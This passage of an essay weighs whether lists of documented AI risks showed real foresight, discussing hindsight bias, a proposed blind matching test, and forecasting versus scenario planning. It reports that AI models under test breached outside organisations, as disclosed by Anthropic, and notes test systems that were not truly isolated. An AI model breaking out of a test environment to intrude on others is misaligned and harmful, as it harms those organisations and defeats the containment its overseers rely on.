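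People can easily give the warnings too much credit. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who have been told how an event turned out think it was more foreseeable than people who have not. Searching old documents for a match makes this worse because they list so many risks. Grey and Segerie cite a collection of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, and almost any incident would resemble one of them. A fairer test would mix real incidents with invented ones and ask people who did not know which were which to look for matches in the list. If they found matches for 90% of the real incidents and 80% of the invented ones, a match would be very weak evidence of foresight.

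With that caution, the breaches give most support to scenario planners and to those who favour resilience. A company that took the general warning seriously could have checked whether its test systems were really cut off from the outside world without needing a probability. Critics of forecasting can point out that, as with the pandemic, people knew this kind of event could happen but not when or where. Defenders of subjective probability can reply that forecasters can be scored only on questions somebody has asked. By 2025 the idea was familiar enough for someone to have asked a clear question about it, such as "Will an AI agent under test break into an outside organisation before 2027?"

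AI models have now breached other organisations during tests, so forecasters can begin to estimate how often such breaches occur. Their estimates will depend on what companies disclose. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had breached other organisations in tests going back to April. A forecaster who calculated a base rate from public reports in June would have missed these breaches.
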